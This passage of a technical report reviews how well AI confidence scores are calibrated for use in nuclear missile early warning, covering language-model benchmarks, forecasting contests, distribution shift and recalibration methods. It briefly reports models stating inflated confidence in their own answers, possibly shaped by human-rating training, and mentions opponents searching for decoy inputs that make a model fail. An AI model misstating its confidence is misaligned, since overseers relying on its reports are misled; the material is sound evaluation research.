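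The argument is correct in principle, but someone has to find the right threshold. Yi and Seo chose theirs using past icing events, but nobody can set a nuclear threshold using past attacks. Yi and Seo also counted false alarms on the same events, and they acknowledge that their figures describe the trade-off the model could achieve, not the performance of a threshold fixed in advance.

To limit the false-alarm rate, engineers need only the distribution of scores on attack-free days, which makes this easier than full calibration. But even decades of data would contain almost no scores near the threshold. To learn how many attacks the threshold would miss, or to weigh misses against false alarms, they would also need data on how the system scores attacks, which calibration requires too.

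Storm forecasting shows how scores that are too high or too low can affect results when the threshold is fixed. In *A Free Knob*, Munim, Saiem and colleagues (2026) examined models that predict radar images of storms. The standard benchmark counts a hit when the forecast and the observed storm both exceed a fixed intensity. Only about one pixel in 1,200 reaches the highest intensity it uses. They rescaled each model's output to match the observed range of intensities, without changing which of any two pixels was more intense. One model's benchmark score rose by 80%, and the winner changed in 64 of 450 comparisons between pairs of forecasting systems.

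"Calibration" in that study means matching intensities, not probabilities, but in both cases a model can rank cases well and still do badly at a threshold set on a different scale. In a related experiment with satellite images, the gain from rescaling grew steadily as the events became rarer. The rescaling took little effort because the researchers had plenty of observed storms to fit it to.

The objection also applies only if the score is used solely to trigger an alarm. The people and software receiving the Defense Innovation Unit's alerts would have reason to treat the score as a probability. Lane, who works at the defence company QinetiQ, lists combining the outputs of several systems among the main reasons to care about calibration. Yi and Seo note that using costs to decide how probable an event must be before acting also assumes perfect calibration.

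A model trained on balanced data might give a score of 99% when the true probability of an attack in the reference case is 0.027%. With the illustrative costs used earlier, that probability justifies waking an officer, but not dispersing bombers or launching missiles. Anyone who read the score as a probability would conclude that all three were justified.

A single threshold also fails when the base rate changes. If the daily risk of attack rose from 2.7 in a million to 1%, the score at which an attack became as likely as not would fall from 99.99973% to 99%. Software that reported a likelihood ratio instead of a probability would let each user apply a current estimate of the risk, and would make clear that the number didn't already account for the political situation. The ratio would still have to be accurate at extreme values, and a developer who couldn't show that it was would do better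 to issue the alarm without a number.

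## How well calibrated current AI models are

Much of the newest public data on calibration comes from large language models, the systems behind chatbots. These models are not missile classifiers, but one might well be part of the software the Defense Innovation Unit wants, which would merge sensor data with written intelligence reports. In recent tests, the models' confidence scores were off by an average of about 3 to more than 50 percentage points, depending on the model, the task and how researchers obtained the score.

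### Three ways to get a confidence score

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token. For a multiple-choice question, researchers can turn these probabilities into a confidence score:

confidence in A = probability of "A" ÷ total probability of "A", "B", "C" and "D"

If "A" has a probability of 60%, the other three letters have 20% between them and all other tokens share the remaining 20%, the confidence in A is 75%.

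Token probabilities are precise, but they measure how likely a piece of text is to come next, which can differ from how likely an answer is to be right. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* that when a model reasons in writing before it answers and concludes that the answer should be C, it is almost certain to write "C" next, even if C is wrong. Token probabilities are also not always available. Michael and colleagues could not get them for OpenAI's o3.

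Researchers can instead ask the model how confident it is, either as a percentage or as a phrase such as "somewhat high". This works with any chatbot, but the model generates the number as text, like the rest of its answer, and rounds it much as people do. In tests by Michael and colleagues, 91% of the percentages from ordinary chat models were multiples of five, compared with 61% of those from models trained to reason at length and fewer than 1% of token probabilities.

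Another approach is to ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. If 17 of 20 answers are the same, the confidence score is 85%. This measures consistency, so a model that makes the same mistake every time scores 100%.

Whole-number percentages and repeated answers are too coarse for very rare events. The smallest whole percentage above zero is 1%, which is 3,700 times the daily base rate in the reference case. A model that gave an attack a 1% chance every day would predict three or four attacks a year instead of one in 1,000 years, and a model that gave 0% would rule an attack out. With repeated answers, the model would have to run about 365,000 times a day for a single "attack" answer to represent the base rate. Token probabilities can be this small, but they may still be inaccurate. A developer could also ask for odds such as 1 in 300,000, but the tests described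 below asked for ordinary probabilities or percentages.

### The same model can give very different scores

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared several methods on six open models using MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. The table shows the results for one of the larger models, Llama 3.1 70B, in the chat format that most people use. "P(True)" means asking the model whether a proposed answer is correct and reading the probability of the token "true".

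| Source of the confidence score | Expected calibration error (ECE) |
|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's letter | 0.11 |
| P(True) | 0.11 |
| Stated percentage | 0.41 |
| Phrase from "very low" to "very high" | 0.45 |

The stated percentages look almost four times as badly calibrated as the token probabilities, although both come from the same model and questions. This is partly due to the test's design. For every method except the first, the researchers proposed each of the four options separately and asked how likely it was to be correct. Only one option could be right, so the four scores should have added up to 100%. When the options were presented as the model's own answers, the scores added up to between 198% and 315%, depending on the method, averaged across the models.

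By contrast, Michael and colleagues found that for GPT-4o and two Llama models, stated confidence was about as well calibrated as token probabilities, and often slightly better. They had asked each model to give probabilities for all the options in a single reply, which may explain the difference. If so, a warning model should rate all the explanations for a hot spot together, including missile, aircraft, sunlight and sensor fault, because it might rate every one of them as probable if it considered them one at a time.

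Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that a model's confidence in an answer depends on who appears to have given it. They placed identical answers either in the user's message or in the model's own turn of the conversation. On average, confidence was higher for answers in the model's turn, by 16 percentage points for P(True), 18 for stated percentages and 27 for phrases. The researchers inserted every option themselves instead of letting the model choose, so the effect came from the answer's position in the conversation. The effect was smaller for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, at 8 to 22 points.

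This suggests a simple remedy: present the model's answer as though the user had written it, then ask for a confidence score. On MMLU, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that this lowered the average ECE by 0.10 to 0.26, depending on the method. But the reduction was only 0.02 for the percentages Llama 3.1 70B stated, and the scores for the four options still added up to well over 100% on average.

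The largest source of error in the token probabilities was the training that turns a raw text predictor into a helpful assistant. This training raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 percentage points but raised the ECE by 0.13. The chat format added another 0.03. The ECE rose by very different amounts across models, from 0.06 to 0.11 for Llama 3.1 70B and from 0.06 to 0.42 for the much smaller Gemma 3 4B. Michael and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings may contribute, because people may prefer answers that sound confident. A developer building a warning system could start from a raw model, but would lose some accuracy and the ability to follow instructions reliably.

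### An exam designed to defeat models

The largest calibration errors come from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions that Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety collected from academic experts. Each model answers each question and states its confidence. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard reports a root-mean-square calibration error, which squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy before averaging them. Large gaps therefore count for more, and the result is never lower than the ECE for the same groups of answers.

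The most accurate model on the leaderboard got 54.8% of the questions right and had a calibration error of 39 percentage points. The next two had almost the same accuracy, 46.5% and 46.4%, but calibration errors of 20 and 51 points. A model's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how far to trust its confidence scores. Among the ten most accurate models, the published errors range from 20 to 57 points, and no error is given for Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5. The oldest and weakest models have errors of up to 89 points.

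This large apparent improvement may reflect higher accuracy, because a model's calibration error can fall just because it gets more answers right. The least accurate model on the board got 2.7% right with an error of 89, which matches a constant confidence of 92%. The top model got 54.8% right with an error of 39, which matches a constant confidence of 94%. The error could therefore have fallen by 50 points without the models becoming any less confident. The model with an error of 20 is better evidence of progress. Its average confidence cannot have been more than about 67%, because the calibration error is always at least as large as the gap between average confidence and accuracy.

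The way the organisers chose the questions also inflates the calibration errors. A question with an exact answer could enter the exam only if several leading models had got it wrong, and only about 13,000 of more than 70,000 submissions passed the difficulty test. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 70% confidence to each of 1,000 answers, of which 300 are wrong. On an exam made up of those 300 questions, the model would have 70% confidence and no correct answers, so its calibration error would appear to be 70 percentage points. The effect is weaker for newer models, because the organisers filtered the questions using older ones, but it persists if the newer models tend to make the same mistakes.

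The exam is therefore a poor guide to calibration on ordinary questions. It may be a better guide to calibration on serious false alarms, because these have also been filtered, in their case by the crews' ordinary checks. A confidence score that is right on average could be much too high for such alarms.

### Overconfident on hard questions, underconfident on easy ones

Michael and colleagues tested how calibration changes with difficulty. They published their analysis plan in advance, which makes it harder to select flattering results afterwards. Across 11 models and six sets of questions, average stated confidence was 88% and average accuracy was 79%. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles and when judging whether an answer was made up. On easier science and reading questions, all but the smallest were underconfident.

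Those sets differ in subject as well as difficulty, so the researchers also wrote LifeEval, a set that varies only in difficulty. The model receives a person's sex and current age, guesses the age at which the person will die, and states the probability that the guess is correct to within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. The researchers could calculate the true probability that a guess is correct from official US life tables.

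| Required precision | Average stated confidence | Actual probability of success |
|---|---|---|
| Within 1 year | 34.2% | 9.6% |
| Within 20 years | 80.5% | 92.0% |

The models were less confident on harder questions, but their confidence fell by less than their accuracy did. People show the same pattern, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. It appears whenever confidence follows difficulty only loosely, so it can occur without a general tendency toward overconfidence.

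Models that reason at length were far better calibrated on LifeEval, with an average ECE of 0.037 compared with 0.150 for the chat models. The best, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 0.025. The correlation between stated confidence and the true probability was 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the chat models. All 11 models are from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better. LifeEval is also a favourable test, because the models may have seen the life tables in training and the question itself shows how hard it is.

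Both kinds of error could matter in early warning. A model with this pattern would give too high a confidence score on an ambiguous alarm, which is a hard question. On a quiet day the question is very easy, and the model would be slightly underconfident that there was no attack. When the true risk is a few in a million, even slight underconfidence greatly overstates the danger.

### Best performance and consistency

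A model that can answer a question correctly once may not do so every time. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) measured this difference using 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants, and the researchers asked 18 models each question several times.

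The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, and they could solve every family when allowed several tries. Their average success rate fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and all the variants in a family. Across all 18 models, the gap between a model's best and consistent performance ranged from 8 to 80 percentage points.

Some of that gap follows from arithmetic. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. Kelly and colleagues also chose questions that at least one of five leading models had got wrong at least once in four tries, so the error rates are higher than they would be on a random sample of easy questions.

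An error rate of 2% to 4% means 20,000 to 40,000 errors per million answers, but for half of its alarms to be real, a system in the reference case could raise only 2.7 false alarms per million days. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning reduced these errors much less than it reduced errors on text. The pictures were ordinary images, not infrared data, so the result does not apply directly to satellites, but it suggests that developers should not assume longer reasoning will fix mistakes in perception.

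Kelly and colleagues' results also bear on the use of agreement between a model's repeated answers as a confidence score. Different answers to the same easy question are a useful sign that something is wrong, but this check misses errors the model repeats every time, such as misreading a picture in the same way. Testing close variants of a question should expose some of these consistent errors, but it takes more computing time, and a warning system has to work quickly.

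### Forecasting

Forecasting is closer to early warning than answering exam questions is, because the answer does not yet exist and the evidence is incomplete. AI systems have improved quickly at forecasting. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters from Metaculus, a forecasting platform, with a team of the ten best AI bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, down from 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as this summer's about 94% of the time, so the result is a statistical tie.

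People took the top four places in a combined ranking of individual people and bots. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points and did much worse than the team of ten, so adding more models does not always improve a forecast.

*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports similar results on another benchmark, but the comparison with humans relies on a statistical extrapolation because their predictions date from 2024.

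These contests score overall accuracy, but *Prophet Arena*, a benchmark based on the prediction market Kalshi, reports calibration separately. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) used it to test 23 models on 1,367 events that were settled by October 2025, about three-quarters of them in sport. Each model received the same news articles and the current market prices. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 both had an ECE of about 0.04, compared with 0.069 for the market prices. Weaker models had ECEs from 0.06 to 0.2.

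An average error of 4 percentage points is good by the standards of human judgement. The models could see traders' prices, which may partly explain the low error. Many of the forecasts were also easy. A question such as who will win a basketball championship produces a separate forecast for each team, and nearly all of them will lose.

Models do worse without outside information. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) tested five models, without news or market prices, on 300 Kalshi questions that were settled after the models' training data ended. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest ECE, at 0.120, and GPT-5.2 had the highest, at 0.395. Only Claude had a better Brier score than always forecasting the 40% base rate.

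The figure for GPT-5.2 is probably much too high. Nel asked each model for a yes-or-no answer and then for the probability of "yes". GPT-5.2 gave a probability below 50% only once, yet it got 65% of the questions right, which would have been impossible if it had answered "yes" nearly every time. It seems to have often answered "no" and then stated its confidence in that answer. Read as confidence in its own answers, its probabilities averaged 80%, so it was still overconfident by about 15 points. Nel concluded that extra reasoning makes calibration worse, but this result is weak evidence for that, and the LifeEval results suggest the opposite. Warning software could easily make a similar mistake. If a model replies "no attack, 95%" and the next program reads the number as the probability of "yes", it will record a 95% chance of attack.

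Models showed only modest skill in a larger test that gave them no news or market prices. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) used 3,000 questions from Polymarket, another prediction market. On questions settled after mid-2025, four Claude models had Brier scores of 0.183 to 0.192, an improvement of 11% to 15% over the score of about 0.216 for always giving the base rate. Newer versions were no better than older ones, and Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly worse than Opus 4.1. Much of the rapid progress in the Metaculus tournament may therefore come from better searching and from the software that bot makers build around the models, neither of which was allowed in this test.

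### Forecasts below 10%

The most relevant forecasts for early warning are those that give an event a very small chance. Nel groups forecasts into bands ten percentage points wide, so the lowest band runs from 0% to 10%. The table shows how many of each model's forecasts fell in that band and how often the forecasted events happened.

| Model | Forecasts below 10% | Average forecast | Events that happened |
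|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 36 | 5.4% | 7 (19%) |
| Kimi-K2 | 38 | 4.7% | 10 (26%) |
| Qwen3-235B | 73 | 3.9% | 26 (36%) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 10 | 4.8% | 2 (20%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 1 | 3.0% | 0 |

The models made 158 forecasts below 10%, averaging 4.5%, but 28% of the events happened. The confusion about "yes" and "no" probably doesn't explain this, because a model is unlikely to choose an answer that it thinks has only a 5% chance of being right. The small sample is a bigger concern. Claude's 36 forecasts are compatible with a true frequency of about 8% to 36%, although even the bottom of that range is higher than the 5.4% it gave. The five models also answered the same 300 questions, so the 158 forecasts contain less information than forecasts of 158 separate events would.

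The results are better when models have current information. Yang and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3, the best-calibrated model on *Prophet Arena*, was almost always right when it gave a probability below 10% or above 90%. Their chart of o3's calibration also uses bands of ten percentage points.

Each set of bands puts forecasts of 5%, 1% and one in a million in the same band. Narrower bands would need many more questions. If Claude had made 36 perfectly calibrated forecasts of 1%, there would have been a 70% chance that none of the events happened. No events happening is also the most likely result if the true chance of each is one in a million.

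### Percentage points and parts per million

The lowest expected calibration error (ECE) on *Prophet Arena* is about 0.04, an average error of 40,000 parts per million. That is about 15,000 times the base rate in the reference case, 2.7 parts per million. A model that was wrong by 4 percentage points on a quiet day would be useless for estimating the probability of an attack.

But an average error of 4 points may be spread unevenly across the scale. Most of it could come from forecasts in the middle, with almost none near zero. The average could also be this low despite a serious error near zero, as the earlier examples of ECE showed. These benchmarks therefore don't show whether a language model could meet the reference case's requirements.

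A ratio of odds is a fairer measure of the models' error than a difference in percentage points. Events that Claude Opus 4.5 forecast at 5.4% on average happened 19% of the time, so its stated odds were about four times too low. If a warning model's odds were wrong by the same factor, a reported 50% chance of attack would mean a true probability of about 19% or 81%, depending on the direction of the error. Either error would be serious, but a commander would still be right to treat the alarm as far more than routine. However, 5.4% is about 20,000 times the reference case's base rate, and nobody has measured whether the factor stays near four at probabilities as small as that base rate.

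Question answering also differs from sensor classification. Developers can recalibrate a missile classifier on real launches, and it won't necessarily share a chatbot's tendency to round confidence scores to the nearest 5% or give higher scores to its own answers. None of the benchmarks here tests that kind of model, so they provide little evidence about how well calibrated it would be at identifying launches.

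Forecasting tests bear more directly on whether a launch is part of an attack, since that judgement may draw on intelligence reports and political context. In *Prophet Arena*, Yang and colleagues found that several leading models made better forecasts than the prediction market long before an event was settled, but the market overtook them in the final hours as news arrived. This is discouraging for missile warning, where the useful evidence would arrive within minutes. Slow searching may partly explain the result, since all the models relied on the same search tool, built on the older GPT-4o.

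## What happens to calibration when conditions change

Most of these tests measured calibration on one fixed set of questions, but a warning model would stay in use for years while sensors, missiles and politics changed. In most tests published in 2026, calibration got worse when conditions changed, and a correction fitted to the old conditions sometimes made it even worse. AI weather forecasts are an important exception.

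### Four kinds of shift

When the frequency of attacks changes but nothing else does (a prior shift), a formula can correct the scores. No general formula exists for other kinds of distribution shift.

| What changes | Example in missile warning | Why the old scores may be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | A new satellite sensor, or sunlight at an odd angle | The same events produce different data |
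| Classes | A missile of an unknown type | The training data contained nothing like it |
| Meaning | A test launch during a war | The same data imply a different chance of attack |
| Deliberate deception | Decoys or false data | An opponent chooses inputs that cause errors |

The Space Force is about to field a new generation of satellites, so new sensors will arrive, and even a small change in the inputs could matter. A system with a d′ of 6.9 and one false alarm per 1,000 years meets the reference case's standard. If a new sensor raised all of that system's scores by half a standard deviation, it would raise a false alarm about every 107 years, and only about 10% of its alarms would be real. If the scores rose by a full standard deviation, false alarms would come every 14 years. Attack scores would rise by the same amount as the others, so d′ and AUC would not change, and a test of how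 well the system ranks cases would not reveal the problem. If every score fell by one standard deviation, the system would catch 91% of attacks instead of 99%.

The meaning of evidence can change even when the sensors work perfectly and every missile is familiar. In peacetime, a launch along a known test route is almost certainly a test, but during a war it could be the start of an attack. War can also weaken evidence, since a salvo of 50 missiles would be much less alarming when one side fires conventional salvos every week than in a quiet year. In both cases the likelihood ratio changes as well as the base rate, so the prior-shift formula is not enough.

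Deception differs from other changes in conditions because an opponent can search for the rare inputs on which a model fails. A model that makes one error per million natural inputs could fail every time against an opponent who has found the right decoy.

### Why confidence can stay high on unfamiliar inputs

Most neural-network classifiers calculate a score for each class and turn the scores into probabilities with the softmax formula:

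probability of class A = e^(score for A) ÷ sum of e^(score) over all classes

These probabilities always add up to 100% across the classes the developers listed. If the list is missile, aircraft and sunlight, the model has to divide 100% among those three even when the real cause is a faulty sensor.

The formula also doesn't account for how far an input lies from the training data. Suppose a simple model uses only brightness. The missiles in its training data have an average brightness of 20 and the other objects 10, and the model's score for "missile" exceeds its score for "other" by the brightness minus 15. The model gives an object with a brightness of 20 a 99.3% probability of being a missile. It gives an object with a brightness of 40, far beyond anything in the training data, only about a 1 in 70 billion chance of not being a missile. A person who saw that reading might well suspect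 a fault. Large neural networks can make the same mistake, because many of them follow a similar straight-line formula far from their training data.

Long training adds to the problem. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, tracked image classifiers and language models as they learned. Calibration was best early on and then worsened, while accuracy hardly improved. Further training of Llama 3 8B on science questions raised its accuracy from 93.0% to 93.4% but more than doubled its expected calibration error (ECE), from 0.028 to 0.063. In one image classifier, pictures given low confidence early in training ended up with almost as much confidence as the easy ones.

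### Corrupted images

In 2017 Guo and colleagues showed that modern neural networks were more overconfident than older ones and proposed temperature scaling, now the standard correction for overconfidence. This method divides all of a model's scores by one number, the temperature *T*, before the softmax step. With two classes, a *T* of 2 turns odds of 10,000 to 1 into odds of 100 to 1. Developers choose the *T* that best fits data held back from training. In 2019 Ovadia and colleagues showed that calibration worsens under distribution shift even when a model keeps some of its accuracy.

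*Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (Dogah, 2026) reviews this history and adds another problem that arises when human labellers disagree. If the labels record only the majority view, the fitted temperature is too low and the model remains overconfident. On language tasks with much disagreement, the best temperature was about 2.2 to 3.5 times the fitted one. Analysts labelling ambiguous launches for a training set could disagree just as much.

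Small errors in *T* matter most for extreme scores. In the reference case, a model trained on balanced data must give odds of 365,000 to 1 in favor of an attack before the actual chance of one reaches 50%. If *T* were 10% too high, the same evidence would seem to give a 24% chance of attack, and if it were 10% too low, an 81% chance.

Recalibration works well while the images stay the same. In *CRS-Bench* (2026), a test of medical image models, it reduced the ECE by 54% to 77%, for example from 0.150 to 0.034 for one model on photographs of the retina. Corrupting the images raised the ECE. For another model on retinal photographs, it rose by 0.128 on average and by 0.418 in the worst case. On images of skin, two models still separated the classes well, but their ECE rose by about 0.1. The ECE of models reading chest X-rays rose much less, by at most 0.038. A model's loss of AUC was only a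 moderate guide to its loss of calibration, so developers have to measure calibration separately.

Corrections fitted to clean images helped less as the images became more damaged. *Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026) tested several on small photographs with noise, blur and other damage at five levels of severity. The ECE rose steadily with severity for every method. The paper's new method had the lowest ECE among the methods that needed no examples of unfamiliar data. Temperature scaling was often better than no correction, but it did much worse under severe damage, especially noise.

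Satellite images are closer to missile warning. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) added artificial cloud, sensor noise and motion blur to satellite images and tested models that classify land. By the fourth level of cloud, temperature scaling gave a higher ECE than no correction. Under the most severe sensor noise, the models' accuracy ranks were almost unrelated to their calibration ranks. Under some conditions, the more accurate models were worse at giving lower confidence to their wrong answers. These were ordinary satellite images with simulated damage, not infrared data, but a buyer who chose the warning model that was most accurate in clear conditions could not assume that its confidence scores would be the best calibrated in bad ones.

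Averaging several models' predictions, a common way to reduce overconfidence, lowered some measures of calibration error on corrupted street scenes but was not a reliable remedy, according to *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026). Temperature scaling also failed to help two small models that answer questions about degraded pictures. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) attributes this to a basic limit of the method, which can spread probability more evenly but cannot add information about which answers are wrong.

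### Language models on new subjects

Language models have the same problem when developers calibrate them on one set of questions and use them on another. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) fitted temperatures for four open models, either on multiple-choice questions like those in the test or on general instructions and answers. The table shows the ECE on the multiple-choice test.

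| Model | No correction | Temperature from similar questions | Temperature from different material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.178 | 0.022 | 0.251 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.058 | 0.029 | 0.095 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.112 | 0.059 | 0.061 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.335 | 0.056 | 0.274 |

The right temperature reduced Llama's calibration error by almost nine-tenths, while the wrong one increased it by two-fifths. Only OLMo's correction remained almost as effective when conditions changed. Temperature scaling had improved all four models when the questions were similar, so nobody could have predicted this from those results.

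Jin and colleagues also changed the models themselves, through training that discourages very concentrated probabilities. On the test with different training material, all four models then had an ECE between 0.038 and 0.105, lower than with no correction. But Mistral's accuracy fell from 60% to 52%, and for Llama the method was far worse than temperature scaling when similar questions were available.

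A correction that needs no answer key would suit subjects where correct answers are scarce. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, asked a model each calibration question twice, recorded whether the two answers agreed, and fitted a curve to predict the rate of agreement from the model's token probabilities. On mathematics, this reduced the average expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.102 to 0.045. When they fitted the curve on one set of mathematics questions and used it on another, the ECE was 0.140, worse than the 0.101 without correction. On general questions, a curve fitted on a different question set lowered the ECE from 0.290 to 0.180, while a curve fitted on the same set lowered it to about 0.094.

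A version that learned confidence from the model's internal activity stayed better calibrated after the shifts. Its ECE was 0.095 on new mathematics questions and 0.157 on new general ones. When it was calibrated on some languages and tested on others, its ECE was 0.076, compared with 0.135 for uncorrected token probabilities. Zollo and colleagues point out that the method's mathematical guarantee no longer applies after any of these shifts. Even without a shift, the guarantee covers whether answers agree with each other, not whether they are right.

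They also measured agreement among 100 fresh answers to each question. The shifts barely affected the calibration of this measure, with an ECE of 0.037 before and 0.035 after on mathematics, because it uses no calibration data that could go out of date. Agreement still misses errors that the model repeats, and generating 100 reasoned answers would be hard within the five seconds that the Defense Innovation Unit allows.

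Training a model to state its confidence can produce calibration that holds up better when conditions change. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) trained models on mathematics problems and then tested them on other subjects. The models gave one confidence score before reasoning, trained on the share of several attempts that succeeded, and another after answering, trained on whether that answer was right. The table shows the ECE for a model with 30 billion parameters.

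| Training | Mathematics | Graduate-level science | Trivia | Obscure facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for correct answers only | 0.162 | 0.400 | 0.418 | 0.942 |
| One confidence score, before reasoning | 0.023 | 0.190 | 0.183 | 0.756 |
| CALIBER, score after the answer | 0.022 | 0.025 | 0.111 | 0.399 |

The two methods that trained confidence look equally well calibrated on mathematics. But the model with one score gave nearly the same confidence to every answer, which happened to match its 83% accuracy. Its accuracy on the other subjects was 61%, 62% and 5%, and each time its ECE was close to the drop from 83%. It seems to have kept the confidence it had learned on mathematics. A test on familiar questions could have revealed this only if it also measured how well the scores separated right answers from wrong ones.

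CALIBER's result on science is the best evidence here that calibration can hold when the subject changes, though the test had only 198 questions. On obscure facts, the model was right 5% of the time and its average confidence was probably about 45%. Finlay and colleagues swapped the training targets of the two scores in a smaller model. On mathematics, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.024 with the swap and 0.028 without it, but on obscure facts it was 0.529 with the swap and 0.296 without it. A developer who had only the results on mathematics, the training subject, would have chosen the swap, even though it did worse on obscure facts.

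Xie and colleagues had similar results with a method that holds a model close to its better-calibrated early state. After training on easy science questions, an ordinary Llama 3 8B had an ECE of 0.065 on those questions and 0.254 on common-sense questions. Their method lowered these figures to 0.017 and 0.125. This halved the error on the common-sense questions, but it was still about seven times the error on the science questions.

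### Alarm systems in new settings

A well-known sepsis alarm from Epic, an American hospital software company, did worse outside Epic's own tests. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. In 2021 Wong and colleagues tested the alarm on about 38,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. At the threshold they examined, it missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, and only 12% of its alarms were right. Epic and Wong's team defined sepsis differently, which may explain part of the gap. Epic later revised the model and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients before using it.

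*Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences* tested whether a limit on false alarms holds in later periods, using prices of 350 American shares from 2004 to 2011. Its models predicted whether a statistical test would soon begin to flag a share's price as accelerating abnormally. For each of five test periods, the study set the thresholds on earlier data, froze them, and counted the false alerts that followed. The table gives the results for forecasts ten trading days ahead.

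| Target: false alerts per share per year | Model trained on a balanced sample | Model trained on all the data |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 1.16 |
| 1 | 1.03 | 1.51 |
| 2 | 1.64 | 1.84 |

The balanced model's false alerts stayed within about 20% of each target, which would be good enough for many purposes. The other model raised more than twice as many false alerts as the strictest target allowed. Both models overshot that target the most, which is a bad sign for very rare alarms, although five test periods are too few to establish a pattern. The reference case allows one false alarm in 1,000 years, which is 500 times stricter than the strictest target tested here.

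The model trained on all the data failed badly in the second half of 2010. Its AUC for ten-day forecasts was 0.137, so shares that the test was about to flag usually scored lower than the rest. The inputs looked normal, and their average change from the training data was less than half that of another period in which the ranking did not reverse. A monitor that checked only for unusual inputs would therefore have missed the failure.

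Instead, four of the 17 inputs, all measures of price volatility or lopsidedness, had reversed their usual relationship with the outcome. These reversals can't be the whole explanation, because some of the same inputs also reversed for five-day forecasts, which remained accurate. The author suggests checking recent outcomes for such reversals before using a model's scores. Missile warning crews could do that for launches but not for attacks, because attacks are too rare to provide recent outcomes.

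Updating a model can also change what its scores mean. The model was retrained for each period, and the same score could imply a different risk after each retraining. When the five-day forecasts from all periods were ranked together, replacing each score with its rank among the same model's recent scores roughly quadrupled one measure of ranking quality. An officer who had learned how often a score of 90% was right might have to relearn it after a model update.

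### Record-breaking heat

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from weather forecasting. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares two AI systems with the main European physics-based forecast for 2022. It defines a record as a temperature above every temperature at the same place, month and hour between 1979 and 2017, the years that usually supply the training data for such models. Each system produced about 50 or more alternative forecasts each time, so the researchers could calculate probabilities.

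In forecasts made three days ahead, heat records occurred about 0.97 times as often as the better AI system predicted and 1.48 times as often as the physical model predicted. Depending on how far ahead the forecast was, 39% to 45% of records were hotter than all of the physical model's alternative forecasts, compared with 9% to 21% for the two AI systems. A standard statistical correction reduced the physical model's misses to about the AI systems' level, but the corrected model predicted too many records.

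Zhang and colleagues had earlier concluded the opposite, that AI models underestimate records. Wessel and colleagues argue that they found this because they tested AI models that give a single forecast. A model trained to minimise squared error predicts the average of what might happen. Given a 10% chance of 40°C and a 90% chance of 30°C, it forecasts 31°C, so it never predicts the extreme. A model that gives probabilities doesn't have this problem.

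The AI advantage over the physical model was smaller at weather stations, where about 51% of records exceeded all of an AI system's alternative forecasts, compared with about 63% for the physical model. The results also depended on which reconstruction of the 2022 weather the researchers treated as the truth. Two standard reconstructions contain about 620,000 and 800,000 records but agree on only 320,000, and the physical model sometimes did better when the researchers used the other reconstruction.

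This is good evidence that AI probabilities can stay calibrated somewhat beyond past experience. But weather forecasting has some advantages, since a record temperature in one place may be ordinary in another, the laws of physics do not change, and forecasters get feedback every day. Wessel and colleagues also studied only one variable in one year, and they do not rule out failures further from the training data. The result is therefore more encouraging for recognising launches, which also follow physical laws and occur often, than for judging whether a launch is an attack.

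### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

One remedy is out-of-distribution detection, which flags inputs unlike the training data so that they can be passed to a person. A simple detector flags any input for which the model's highest class probability is low, and others measure how far the input lies from the training examples. Developers can set the share of familiar inputs that a detector flags by mistake, but no method guarantees the share of unfamiliar inputs it will catch, because that depends on which ones arrive.

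Xie and colleagues tested image classifiers on photographs of objects that were not in their training sets. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, an ordinary classifier also accepted 58% to 68% of the unfamiliar ones. Xie and colleagues' method reduced that share by only about two percentage points on average. The test was hard because the unfamiliar photographs were similar in style to the familiar ones, but an early warning system could face the same difficulty, since a new missile may resemble an old one.

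Such a detector also has a base-rate problem. At the Space Force's figure of 6,500 potential missile events a month, flagging 5% of familiar inputs would produce about 325 needless flags. If one event in 10,000 involved an unknown missile and the detector caught 40% of those events, fewer than one flag in 1,000 would be for an unknown missile. Analysts might still find the flags useful if checking each one took only a few seconds.

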